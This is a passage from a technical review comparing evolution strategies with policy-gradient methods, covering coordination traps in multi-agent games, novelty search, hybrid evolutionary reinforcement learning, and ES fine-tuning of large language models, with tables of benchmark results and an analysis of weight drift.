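| Weights that must be right | Copies that succeed | Chance that 100 copies include a success |
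|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.40% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1% |

The simplest finite-difference method, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, changes one parameter at a time, and no single change would open the door. ES changes all the weights at once, but with five weights, 99 out of 100 ES updates still contain no information about the solution.

The effect of those updates depends on how the program treats tied returns. Raisbeck and colleagues show that the raw ES estimate equals a finite-difference estimate plus a noise term, which is proportional to the current return and shrinks as the number of copies grows. Where small changes to the weights don't affect the return, the finite-difference part is zero, leaving only the noise. For example, if 100 independent copies all score 100 and σ is 0.1, the estimated slope for each weight is a random number with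 a standard deviation of 100, although the true slope is zero. Subtracting the average return or using mirrored pairs removes this error. Ranking the returns can bring it back, because a program that orders tied copies by their place in the list still gives them scores from −0.5 to +0.5, which moves the centre in an arbitrary direction.

Real returns are rarely tied, because luck differs between episodes. For example, one copy may hit a chair that another misses. Converting returns to ranks or z-scores scales even tiny differences up to the usual spread, so the centre takes steps of normal length in random directions. After 100 steps of this random walk, the centre is typically about ten step lengths from where it started, and in a space of thousands of weights it will almost never find a small target.

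Occasionally a copy opens the door. The update then moves the centre in the direction of that copy's noise, which shifts all the necessary weights the right way at once but also shifts thousands of irrelevant ones. ES discards the copy, and if the next batches contain no success, random updates can move the centre away again. ES therefore has to find the solution repeatedly, whereas a genetic algorithm that preserves its best individual has to find it only once, provided that the score is reliable enough to identify it.

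The slope of the average return can also point away from the solution. Suppose the robot earns 10 points if two weights are both above zero and loses points if only one is. If both weights are one σ below zero and the penalty exceeds about 2.3 points, raising either weight lowers the average return. ES then moves away from the solution, and using more copies only makes it do so more reliably.

Averaging also hides solutions that need exact values. In the earlier two-peak example, noise with σ = 0.5 cut the narrow peak from a height of 10 to about 2. The height would fall to about 0.08 if three weights had to be that exact, and to about 0.003 if five did.

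### Five agents and one risky action

When the parts are agents, the average over neighbours becomes an average over teammates. In the Climb Game, each agent chooses one of three actions without knowing what the others will do, and all of them receive the same reward. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for n agents, in which the team earns n if everyone picks the coordinated action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does.

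At the start of training, each agent picks each action with probability 1/3. An agent that tries the coordinated action is rewarded only if the other four try it too. An agent that picks one of the two safe actions is rewarded if the other four also play safe. The average rewards are

- coordinated action: 5 · (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.06
- safe action: 2.5 · (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.49.

The safe action earns eight times as much reward on average as the coordinated action, although full coordination gives twice the reward of playing safe. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. It reinforces itself, because each agent that learns to play safe makes the coordinated action less rewarding for the others. If all agents choose the coordinated action with the same probability p, it becomes the better choice only when 5p⁴ exceeds 2.5(1 − p)⁴, which requires p to be above about 0.46, and random play starts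 at 0.33.

ES follows the same averages if its noise makes the agents' choices roughly random and independent. Copies in which a given agent plays safe then score higher on average than copies in which it takes the coordinated action. A genetic algorithm that scores whole teams and keeps the best is more likely to find the coordinated solution. Only one of the 243 combinations of actions earns 5 points, but 100 random teams include it about a third of the time. With ten agents there are 59,049 combinations, so this advantage disappears quickly as teams grow. It also disappears if each agent evolves in its own population and is scored with random partners, because its score is again the average.

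The same trap occurs outside evolutionary search. Castellini and colleagues trained several network designs to predict the reward of a team of six agents. They used 100,000 random joint actions, so no design had to find the coordinated action through its own exploration. Most designs still undervalued that action. A network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions did not learn their values within the training time. Only one design, which added up values for every pair of agents, ranked the coordinated action correctly. A similar design based on groups of three gave it a large negative value, probably because an error on one rare combination adds little to the total error.

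*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) describes two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They succeed if they attack together, but a hunter who attacks alone gets injured, and each hunter's partner initially behaves at random. In the paper's experiment, eight agents hunted eight prey on a grid. Two neighbouring agents earned 10 points if they struck at the same time, and a failed attempt by one agent was penalised. Without a penalty, a method that learns a separate value for each agent and adds them up did as well as one that learns values for pairs of agents. The first method became unreliable as the penalty grew, and failed completely once it reached 1.5 points. At 2 points, three well-known methods that do not represent joint actions ended with a return of zero, while the method with values for all pairs solved the task.

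The trap also affects policy-gradient methods. Böhmer and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Wei and colleagues, who examined the trap in tasks with continuous actions and got better results than a standard policy-gradient method by rewarding randomness in the policy. How serious the problem is depends on the payoffs. Böhmer and colleagues found no advantage from learning values for pairs on a popular set of StarCraft battles and concluded that these tasks very probably do not contain the trap.

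### Rewarding new behavior

A search can also leave a local optimum if it rewards something other than the return. Conti and colleagues combined ES with novelty search, which favors policies that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses how to describe behavior, for example by where a simulated humanoid ends its episode. The algorithm stores the descriptions of past policies in an archive and measures a new policy's novelty as the average distance between its description and the ten most similar ones in the archive.

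NS-ES optimises only novelty, while NSR-ES gives equal weight to return and novelty. NSRA-ES starts with return alone, shifts some weight to novelty whenever progress stalls, and shifts it back when the return improves. All three maintain several centres, five for the humanoid and three for Atari games, and update the more novel ones more often.

In one task, the humanoid could walk in any direction over open ground. In the other, it earned points for distance in one direction, and a small three-walled enclosure stood in its path. The table gives the median score over ten runs. The two tasks use different rewards, so scores can't be compared across columns.

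| Method | Open ground | Enclosure in the path |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. NSRA-ES also walked in at first but got out as the weight on novelty grew. On open ground, constant pressure for novelty lowered the score, but NSRA-ES largely avoided this drop. NS-ES learned to walk without any reward for walking, apparently because a humanoid has to walk to end up somewhere new.

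The researchers also tested the methods on 12 Atari games, with five runs each. In preliminary tests, ES had stopped improving early in five of the games, and NSR-ES had a higher median score than ES in all five. The largest difference was in Frostbite, where NSR-ES scored 2,979 points and ES scored 367. NSRA-ES beat ES in 8 of the 12 games.

Seaquest is the closest example of a task that needs a coordinated solution. The player commands a submarine that shoots fish and has to surface for air. ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot until the air ran out, scoring a median of 960 points. Surfacing lowers the score at first and raises it only if the submarine then goes back to shooting. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5, because it did not reward shooting well. NSR-ES scored 2,329.7. NSRA-ES stayed at 960 until it adjusted its weighting every 10 generations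 instead of every 50. Salimans and colleagues did not encounter this local optimum with their own settings, so ES does not always get stuck there.

These results are good evidence that novelty helps against deception, but they don't separate the benefit of novelty from that of having several centres, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. The Atari versions also needed the game's internal memory to describe behavior during training, although the finished policies used only the screen.

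Whether novelty methods find a coordinated solution depends on how behavior is described. A robot that presses the handle without pushing ends its episode in the same place as one that ignores the door, so it gets no credit if behavior is described by final position. Including the state of the handle would give it credit, but a designer who knows to include it already knows part of the solution. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of precise moves before earning any points, ES and all three novelty methods scored zero.

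### Adding a gradient learner to the population

*Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) introduced Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning, the hybrid in which an evolving population and a gradient learner exchange experience and weights. The population had ten networks, and the gradient learner was DDPG. A copy of the DDPG learner periodically replaces the weakest member of the population, and selection then spreads the copy if it performs well or removes it if it doesn't.

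In their first test, the policy had to keep a double pendulum upright. With rewards given throughout the episode, as is standard for this task, DDPG and the hybrid both needed fewer than 3,000 episodes, while the evolutionary algorithm alone needed about 22,000. The researchers then withheld all rewards until the end of the episode, up to 1,000 steps later. This made no difference to the evolutionary algorithm, which uses only the total reward. DDPG failed completely, and the hybrid solved the task within 10,000 episodes. This version tests delayed reward but does not require several parts to be right at once, because a policy that balances slightly longer still gets a higher total.

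The one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker are closer to that problem. Both earn a small reward for each time step they stay upright, and a fall ends the episode. Walking needs several joints to move together, and a poor attempt usually ends in a fall, so the robot loses the rest of its reward for standing. The evolutionary algorithm learned to stand still in both tasks. The hybrid also stood still at first, but it eventually learned to move and then overtook the policy-gradient method PPO, though it needed more experience to do so. Khadka and Tumer attribute this to the gradient learner, which adds noise to its actions and learns from individual time steps.

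ES eventually matched TRPO on both robots, so not every evolutionary method ends up standing still. For the hopper, Salimans and colleagues had to restrict each part of the action to ten fixed values, because with continuous actions, small weight changes altered its behavior too little for ES to explore well.

On the half-cheetah, leaning forward makes the robot faster, so the gradient favours leaning further until the robot falls over, and the gradient learner often cannot recover. The population still contained individuals that had not leaned too far, and selection kept them. The copied gradient learner ranked among the best in the population 84% of the time, so the population mattered mainly in the rare cases when the learner leaned too far. On a swimming robot, selection discarded the copy 76% of the time. Removing selection from the hybrid reduced performance on these two robots by about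 80%.

### One perturbation for a whole episode

Some researchers claim the opposite, that noise in the weights is better than noise in the actions at finding coordinated sequences of actions. Suppose the robot has to hold the handle down for 20 steps in a row. If it decides independently at each step whether to press, with probability 1/2, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it instead perturbs its weights once before the episode, the same perturbation affects all 20 decisions. If one perturbation in ten produces a policy that presses whatever it touches, the robot succeeds in one episode out of ten.

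The humanoid's sideways and backward gaits, which ES found but which never appeared with TRPO, suggest that the two methods search differently. Salimans and colleagues cite these gaits as evidence that ES explores better than policy gradients, but they do not report how often the gaits appeared or whether they scored better than ordinary walking. The gaits therefore show that ES finds varied solutions, but not that it can find a rare one. The humanoid's reward also includes points for standing and for speed, so a search gets partial credit before it finds a full gait.

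In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only on the far side. Evolution strategies (ES) scored 31.0, while A3C, a policy-gradient method, scored 0.1. A single change of weights can produce a policy that always presses "up" and gets across, whereas random moves up and down mostly cancel out. Exploring with random actions can still work, since DQN does so and scored 25.8. In Venture, where the player explores a maze for treasure, ES scored 760 and A3C 19. But in Montezuma's Revenge, ES scored 0 and A3C 53. That game requires different moves at different moments, and a perturbation that makes the policy consistent doesn't make each move correct.

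The advantage therefore seems to depend on the sequence of actions required. One perturbation can easily produce behavior that follows a simple rule throughout the episode. It is much less likely to produce a series of different moves that are each right for their situation, because the same change of weights affects them all.

Recent work applies the idea to language models, though within policy-gradient training. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) perturbs a model's weights before it writes a response, in training where the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. It argues that ordinary sampling adds unrelated noise at each token, while a change in the weights affects the whole chain of reasoning consistently. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also learns how much noise to add during training. It reports better results than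 standard training from the same number of responses, with most of the gains on harder tests such as competition mathematics and programming.

That pattern fits the claim, since hard problems more often need a long chain of correct steps. However, both methods still update the weights with backpropagation, so they support weight noise as a way to explore, which is separate from how ES averages what it finds. Hard problems may also benefit from more varied attempts for reasons unrelated to coordination.

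In the Sudoku experiment of Zheng and colleagues, the closest comparison between ES and GRPO, ES did better than GRPO on the longest puzzles. But the model already solved about 10% of those before fine-tuning, so complete solutions were not rare. By contrast, a mutation that has to cross a gap of three bits succeeds once in 2.65 million trials. A pretrained model may start with most of the parts right, and good solutions may then lie close to its current weights.

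## Why small populations can improve large pretrained models

Qiu and colleagues scored 30 perturbed copies per update when they trained language models with billions of weights. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights at most. The upper bound that Vemula and colleagues proved for parameter noise grows with the square of the number of weights. Because it is an upper bound, a small population may still succeed, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

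The geometry of the search makes success look even less likely. In a model with seven billion weights, 30 random directions capture on average about one part in 230 million of the gradient's squared length, so nearly all of each update is perpendicular to the gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this that applying evolution strategies (ES) directly to all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" for language models. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from descent directions (weight changes that lower a loss).

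### Results on Countdown

In the Countdown task, the model has to combine a few given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as making 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues trained on 200 such problems and tested on 2,000 others. For every model, the ES runs used 30 copies, σ = 0.001, a learning rate of 0.0005 and 500 updates. If each copy attempts all 200 problems at every update, a run generates three million responses. The policy-gradient runs used the same number of responses but also needed backpropagation.

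The researchers first compared ES with GRPO in GRPO-Zero, a public codebase. For each model, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty and kept the best. The paper's 2026 version adds results from VERL, a more mature library, with its default settings. It also adds Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

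| Model | Before training | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
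| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES has the highest accuracy in every row, but the size of its lead varies widely between comparisons. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it leads GRPO by 22.5 points in the first codebase but Dr. GRPO by only 6.3 in VERL. On the two smallest models, it leads the best alternative by 0.9 and 1.9 points, differences that could be due to chance in the choice of test problems.

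Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model on competition mathematics, where ES was competitive with published models trained by policy gradients. They had no separate validation set and chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their scores on the test benchmarks, a common practice that tends to inflate results. On two kinds of puzzle, they tested only ES. It raised accuracy on small Sudokus from about 2% to more than 66%, and on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI from 0.2% to 29.5%, using a model with 14 billion weights.

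### Stronger baselines change the ranking

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with GRPO in VERL. They trained two models on 200 examples from each of four tasks, using the same batch size and number of responses for both methods. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead was usually between 3 and 4 points, but it was 22.4 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B. ES scored higher only on grade-school math problems with the same Llama model, by 1.4 points.

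Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tuned both ES and GRPO on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and switched off GRPO's KL penalty. ES was ahead on three of their four tasks after 100 updates and on all four after 300.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
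| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Several of these leads are small. With 2,000 test questions and accuracies near 75%, two equally good models would often differ by one or two points by chance. The mathematics test had only 500 questions, so its margin of error is twice as wide. The clearest differences are ES's 4.1-point lead on Countdown after 300 updates and its 6.8-point deficit on chemistry after 100.

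The Countdown results of all three groups look like this side by side:

| Experiment | Model | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, GRPO-Zero | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues, VERL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.8 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues, VERL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues, VERL | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues, VERL | Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 15.2 |
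| Hoy and colleagues, 300 updates of ES | Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 78.6 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES scored 15.7 points higher in Abdi and colleagues' experiment than in Qiu and colleagues', although both used the same ES code. A better GRPO implementation can't explain a difference in ES scores, so the experiments must also differ in some other way. For example, Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation accuracy during training, while Qiu and colleagues report test accuracy after the last update. On Llama, the two ES scores nearly agree, but GRPO scored 14.9% in one experiment and 37.6% in the other, although both used VERL. The GRPO settings are therefore the most likely reason that ES beats GRPO in one Llama comparison and loses to it in the other. Abdi and colleagues list implementation, hyperparameters and evaluation as possible reasons for the conflict, but didn't test them separately.

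All three groups found that 30 copies per update were enough for large gains in models with one billion weights or more, which is surprising even if GRPO does slightly better. The present results do not show that ES is generally a better algorithm than GRPO, and a weak baseline makes it look like one.

### Useful and sideways movement

Dailey and colleagues calculated how much of an ES update is useful. They split each noise vector into a component along the gradient, with signed length u, and a component perpendicular to it. If the reward is linear, a copy's return depends only on u, and its z-score is approximately u. The update is the learning rate α times the average of each noise vector multiplied by its z-score, so the update's component along the gradient is α times the average of u², which is 1 because u has variance 1.

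The centre therefore moves a distance of about α up the slope at every update, whether the model has a thousand weights or seven billion. A larger population doesn't increase this distance. It only reduces the sideways movement, which has a length of about

α · √((d − 1)/N)

for d weights and N copies. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the centre moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit of useful movement.

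This calculation assumes that all differences in score come from the slope. If other irregularities cause half of the variance in the scores, the useful movement falls to about 0.71α. Very small noise increases the share of variance caused by these irregularities, which is why it slowed training in the experiments.

Sideways movement does little damage if the steps are short. In the Countdown and Sudoku experiments, each copy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight. Averaging over 30 copies, with α = 0.0005, reduces the sideways part of the update to about 0.00009 per weight, one eleventh of the noise in each copy. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, the update does about 1/120 as much damage as the noise does to a typical copy, but it still moves half as far along the gradient as that copy. This explains how the centre could improve while every copy scored worse.

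Copies that score badly must still provide information about which directions are good. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 random directions on saved versions of their models, at noise scales from 0.0001 to 0.002. In most cases, directions that did relatively well with large noise also did relatively well with small noise, even though the large noise made every copy worse.

They saw the same pattern in a randomly initialised network with only 60,000 weights, which learned to recognise handwritten digits using 16 copies per update. The centre kept improving while nearly all copies scored below it. Averaging can therefore extract a useful direction from poor copies without pretraining or good solutions nearby.

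### How many directions affect the reward

Averaging alone does not explain why 15,000 units of sideways movement leave the model intact. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the reward landscape has low-dimensional curvature, meaning that a few strongly curved directions determine most of the improvement, while movement in the others changes the reward very little.

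The formula for sideways movement shows why this would help. If only k directions matter, k replaces the number of weights in the formula, and the harmful part of the sideways movement is about α√(k/N) long. With 30 copies and 30 such directions, it is about as long as the useful movement. With 3,000 directions it is ten times as long, and with seven billion it is again about 15,000 times as long. The population therefore has to be large relative to k, which need not grow with the model. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary from the company whose lab took part in the work, reports that larger models have fewer effective curved directions and that 30 to 40 samples are enough.

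Liang and colleagues also use curvature to explain why the reward often rises, peaks and then falls if the training settings stay fixed. The model improves quickly along the steep directions and soon has little left to gain there. Meanwhile, random movement accumulates along the shallow directions. Movement along each one lowers the reward only slightly, but together these reductions eventually exceed the remaining gains. They saw the same rise and fall with GRPO, so the pattern is not specific to ES.

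Hoy and colleagues provide some independent support. They started from the original Qwen3-4B and moved its weights in a straight line along the total change that GRPO had produced. Accuracy rose to its trained level within a very short distance, so a few well-chosen directions can be enough for the gain. Accuracy rose much more slowly along the total change that ES had produced, as expected if most of that change was irrelevant to the task.

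The Sudoku experiments of Dailey and colleagues suggest that the "few" directions that matter number more than a handful. After 500 updates, noise at the training scale reduced the average reward by several standard deviations. If only two or three directions mattered, the damage would vary widely, because some copies would by chance barely move along them and would keep their score. With k equally curved directions, the average damage is √(k/2) times its standard deviation. A drop of three standard deviations therefore requires at least 18 directions, and more if anything else adds variation. The result is consistent with dozens of directions or many thousands. The curvature explanation is plausible and fits the observations, but no experiment so far has determined k precisely enough to predict that 30 copies would work and 5 would not.

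*Hyper-ES* is right that random directions hardly overlap with the gradient, but this doesn't make ES ineffective, because an update can raise the reward even if it is almost entirely irrelevant to it. The objection that ES is unstable is more serious. Movement perpendicular to the gradient can accumulate and eventually lower the reward, and movement that leaves one reward unchanged can still damage other abilities.

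### Making the noise cheaper

Even 30 copies are slow to run if each needs its own version of every weight. A single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, so adding separate noise to each entry requires that many random numbers per copy. The processor has to generate these numbers or fetch them from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic.

EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, uses low-rank noise instead. In the simplest case, it draws two random vectors, a and b, and multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b to fill the matrix. For the example above, it needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The program never has to build the noise matrix, because the output of the perturbed layer for an input x is

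(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b · x).

Suppose a = (1, 2), b = (3, −1) and x = (1, 1). Then b · x = 2, and the noise changes the layer's output by σ · (2, 4). All copies share the original weights W and each adds only its own small correction, so a processor can run many copies together at nearly the speed of ordinary text generation.

The noise matrix has rank one, so all of its rows are multiples of the same vector. Each entry has mean 0 and variance 1, as in ordinary ES, but the entries are no longer independent. For rank r, EGGROLL adds r such matrices and divides the sum by √r.

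With full Gaussian noise, the average update is the gradient of the smoothed objective. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) showed in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that restricting the noise to low rank makes the average update a filtered version of that gradient. If the reward is written as a sum of waves over the weight matrix, the filter weakens the rapidly varying components most, by a factor of 1/(1 + σ²s²/r), where s measures how fast a component varies in a particular direction. Because the filter weakens some directions more than others, it can also turn the update away from the gradient.

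The resulting update may not follow the gradient of any objective. The researchers constructed a reward for a two-by-two weight matrix in which a strict local maximum repels EGGROLL at rank one but attracts it at rank two. This example used σ = 1 and a reward with strong waves on that scale. If the reward is quadratic, EGGROLL's average update equals the exact gradient for every rank and every σ. For other smooth rewards, the leading error from low rank is proportional to σ²/r. This error is small when the reward is nearly quadratic over the region the noise covers, but that region grows with the size of the matrix as well as with σ.

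Kaya and Hashemi also calculated how much the update varies around its average. For a reward with a constant slope, its variance for an m-by-n matrix is proportional to

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r.

The last term comes from using low-rank noise, and for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank one it adds only 0.098%. Low-rank noise is thus almost as informative per copy as full noise, but the dominant term, mn, is still the number of weights in the matrix. EGGROLL reduces the computation per copy but not the number of copies needed, so it cannot explain why 30 are enough.

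LOO-ROLL tries twice as many directions as EGGROLL normally does with the same number of evaluations. EGGROLL normally uses mirrored noise, which takes two evaluations per noise matrix. LOO-ROLL evaluates each matrix once and subtracts the average return of all the other copies, which leaves the average update unchanged. This halved the error of the estimate in tests on parts of language models.

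LOO-ROLL and EGGROLL were compared for equal training time in 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights. LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 settings, or 9 after a correction for running many tests, and never significantly worse. The table shows its gains over EGGROLL in percentage points.

| Model size | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
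| 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 8 billion | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | 7.9 | 8.1 |

These gains are over another version of ES, so they do not show how ES compares with GRPO. They suggest, however, that the simple versions of ES used in most published comparisons can still be improved considerably.

### Good variants around pretrained weights

Another explanation is that, after pretraining, many small changes to a model's weights improve it at any given task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) define solution density as the probability that one random perturbation improves a model's score by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, density at σ = 0.001 rose steadily with model size. If one perturbation in ten is an improvement, for example, a population of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one improved copy.

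Most of the better variants were specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Perturbations that helped most on one task often hurt others, and this specialisation also grew with model size. Pretraining averages over many tasks, so the pretrained model can be a good compromise across them without being the best nearby model for any one task.

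The effect also appeared in a much simpler setting, a small network trained to continue curves. When the network had been trained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, randomly perturbed copies of it continued a test line in many different ways, some of them accurate. Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the predictions, and good solutions were far away. After training on straight lines alone, the network already continued lines almost perfectly, so perturbations could not improve it. Varied pretraining therefore seems to affect how densely good solutions surround the pretrained weights.

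The RandOpt method makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a pretrained model, scores them all on a small training set, and keeps the best 50. It doesn't make a sequence of updates. The 50 models then vote on the answers to new questions. On Countdown, a seven-billion-weight model reached 70% accuracy after 3.2 minutes of training on a cluster of 200 processors. With the same total training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models of up to eight billion weights.

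Voting accounts for much of this success. A single selected model did much worse than 50 voting together, and when the researchers gave PPO, GRPO and ES 50 votes, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. Part of the gain came from putting answers in the right format. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised a three-billion-weight model to 86.7%. Of that gain, 19.0 points came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems the model had previously got wrong. GRPO's gains also came from both.

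Dense solutions could help ES at the start of training, but they can't explain all of its progress. In the runs of Dailey and colleagues, a substantial share of copies beat the centre at first, but that share fell to zero partway through. After that, ES could only follow the slope.

### Similar gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the RandOpt gains and then asked whether they depend on the weights. Perturbing a single block of the network gave much of the improvement, and perturbing only one component of the first block gave at least 85% of it.

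The researchers then left every weight unchanged. Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. For each variant, the researchers added a random number to each token's logit, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. One variant might be slightly more likely to use "therefore" throughout, and another less likely. They selected the best 50 variants and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt.

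The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. "Averaged weights" is one model made by averaging several perturbed models. "Ordinary sampling" takes a majority vote over 50 random responses from the original model, with no selection. RandOpt selected from 5,000 variants, and the logit method from 1,000.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary sampling | RandOpt | Perturbed logits | Averaged weights |
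|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 36.5 |

When both methods chose from 5,000 variants, their results were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each was significantly better on three of the other six. Ordinary sampling did nearly as well on strong models, so most of the gain there comes from collecting different answers and voting. Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary sampling reached at most 34.3%, while RandOpt reached 37.4%.

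A small weight change affects the answer only through the logits, so it has much in common with perturbing the logits directly. A linear estimate of the logit shift predicted 89.7% of the cases where perturbed weights changed the model's choice of token at σ = 0.001, but only 25.3% at σ = 0.006.

A frozen model can achieve accuracy similar to RandOpt's, so RandOpt's accuracy is weaker evidence that expert models lie nearby. This doesn't refute Gan and Isola's density measurements, and Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure around the weights. Dufour and colleagues also tested models only up to seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion.

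The objection applies less directly to ES, which produces one model and needs no vote at inference. A single ES update is closer to the averaged-weights column, which shows gains of at most 1.8 points on these four tasks and losses on two. ES repeats such a step hundreds of times, evaluating new copies around each new centre. Its large gains on Countdown must therefore come from the accumulation of many updates, which doesn't happen when variants of a fixed model vote.

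### Common near the start, rare from scratch

Pretraining can turn a rare solution into a common one. RandOpt produced almost no improvement in models without pretraining, failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights, and began to give large gains at around 1.5 billion. The search procedure was the same in each case, so the difference came from the starting point. Success from the better starting point is therefore not evidence that the search could find the same solution from the worse one.

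Solutions can be common even when a model's accuracy before training is low. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 0.7% of the Countdown problems before ES training, but a small shift in how it checks its work or writes its answers could help with many problems at once. Accuracy is also an average over 200 training problems, so a copy that solves two more gets a higher score even though each answer is only right or wrong. The same is true of the 14-billion-weight model's rise from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, the result that looks most like the discovery of something new.

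Runs in which no copy beats the centre suggest that ES can also move beyond the original neighbourhood, but it needs a slope in the reward to do so. Gan and Isola leave open how far random guessing can take a model beyond its existing abilities. Their gains levelled off as they added guesses and used larger models, and they suspect that further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained model, where good solutions could again be rare.

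Chance alone adds little at this population size. Thirty copies over 500 updates give 15,000 trials. At the three-bit gap, where one mutation in 2.65 million succeeds, 15,000 trials would have about a 0.6% probability of producing at least one success.

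## Weight changes the reward never asked for

ES moves every weight at every update, including weights that have no effect on the reward. Over a long run, these movements can damage abilities that the training task doesn't test.

Suppose the robot with the rear sensor first learned to drive in a busy warehouse, where it used the sensor to avoid carts. Its owner then trains it further in a room where nothing ever stands behind it, so the weights attached to the sensor no longer affect the return. Backpropagation gives these weights a gradient of exactly zero, so a policy gradient method leaves them unchanged. ES changes them too, in the direction of whatever noise happened to accompany a good score. After enough updates, the robot may no longer avoid carts, even though it crosses the room better than before.

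### A random walk on flat ground

An update moves each weight by (α/N) · ΣZᵢεᵢ, where Zᵢ is the z-score of copy i and εᵢ is the noise that copy i received in that weight. A weight that doesn't affect the return therefore still moves by chance. For example, if two copies have z-scores of +1 and −1 and received noise of 0.8 and −0.3 in such a weight, the update moves it by 0.55α.

In their comparison of ES and GRPO on four tasks, Hoy and colleagues derived how these movements add up:

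1. The weight has no effect on the return, so the z-scores are independent of its noise. Its movement averages zero, with variance (α²/N²) · ΣZᵢ².
2. The squares of the z-scores average 1, so ΣZᵢ² = N and the variance is α²/N.
3. Each update draws fresh noise, so after T updates the variance is α²T/N.
4. Adding up d such weights gives the expected squared distance from the starting point:

E‖Δθ‖² = α²Td/N.

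Because z-scores always have the same spread, ES keeps moving at full speed after the model has stopped improving.

The random walk is limited only in directions that affect the reward. Near a peak, each update pulls the centre back by a fraction of its distance from the peak. If that fraction is 1%, the variance levels off at about 50 updates' worth of random movement. A flat direction has no pull, so the variance grows for as long as training lasts.

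A noiseless gradient doesn't move the weights in flat directions. Hoy and colleagues use it as an idealised model of GRPO, whose gradient is noisy because it is estimated from sampled responses. Most weights in a language model affect the probabilities of those responses at least slightly, so this noise can make the weights drift under GRPO too, but in practice they drift far less than under evolutionary search.

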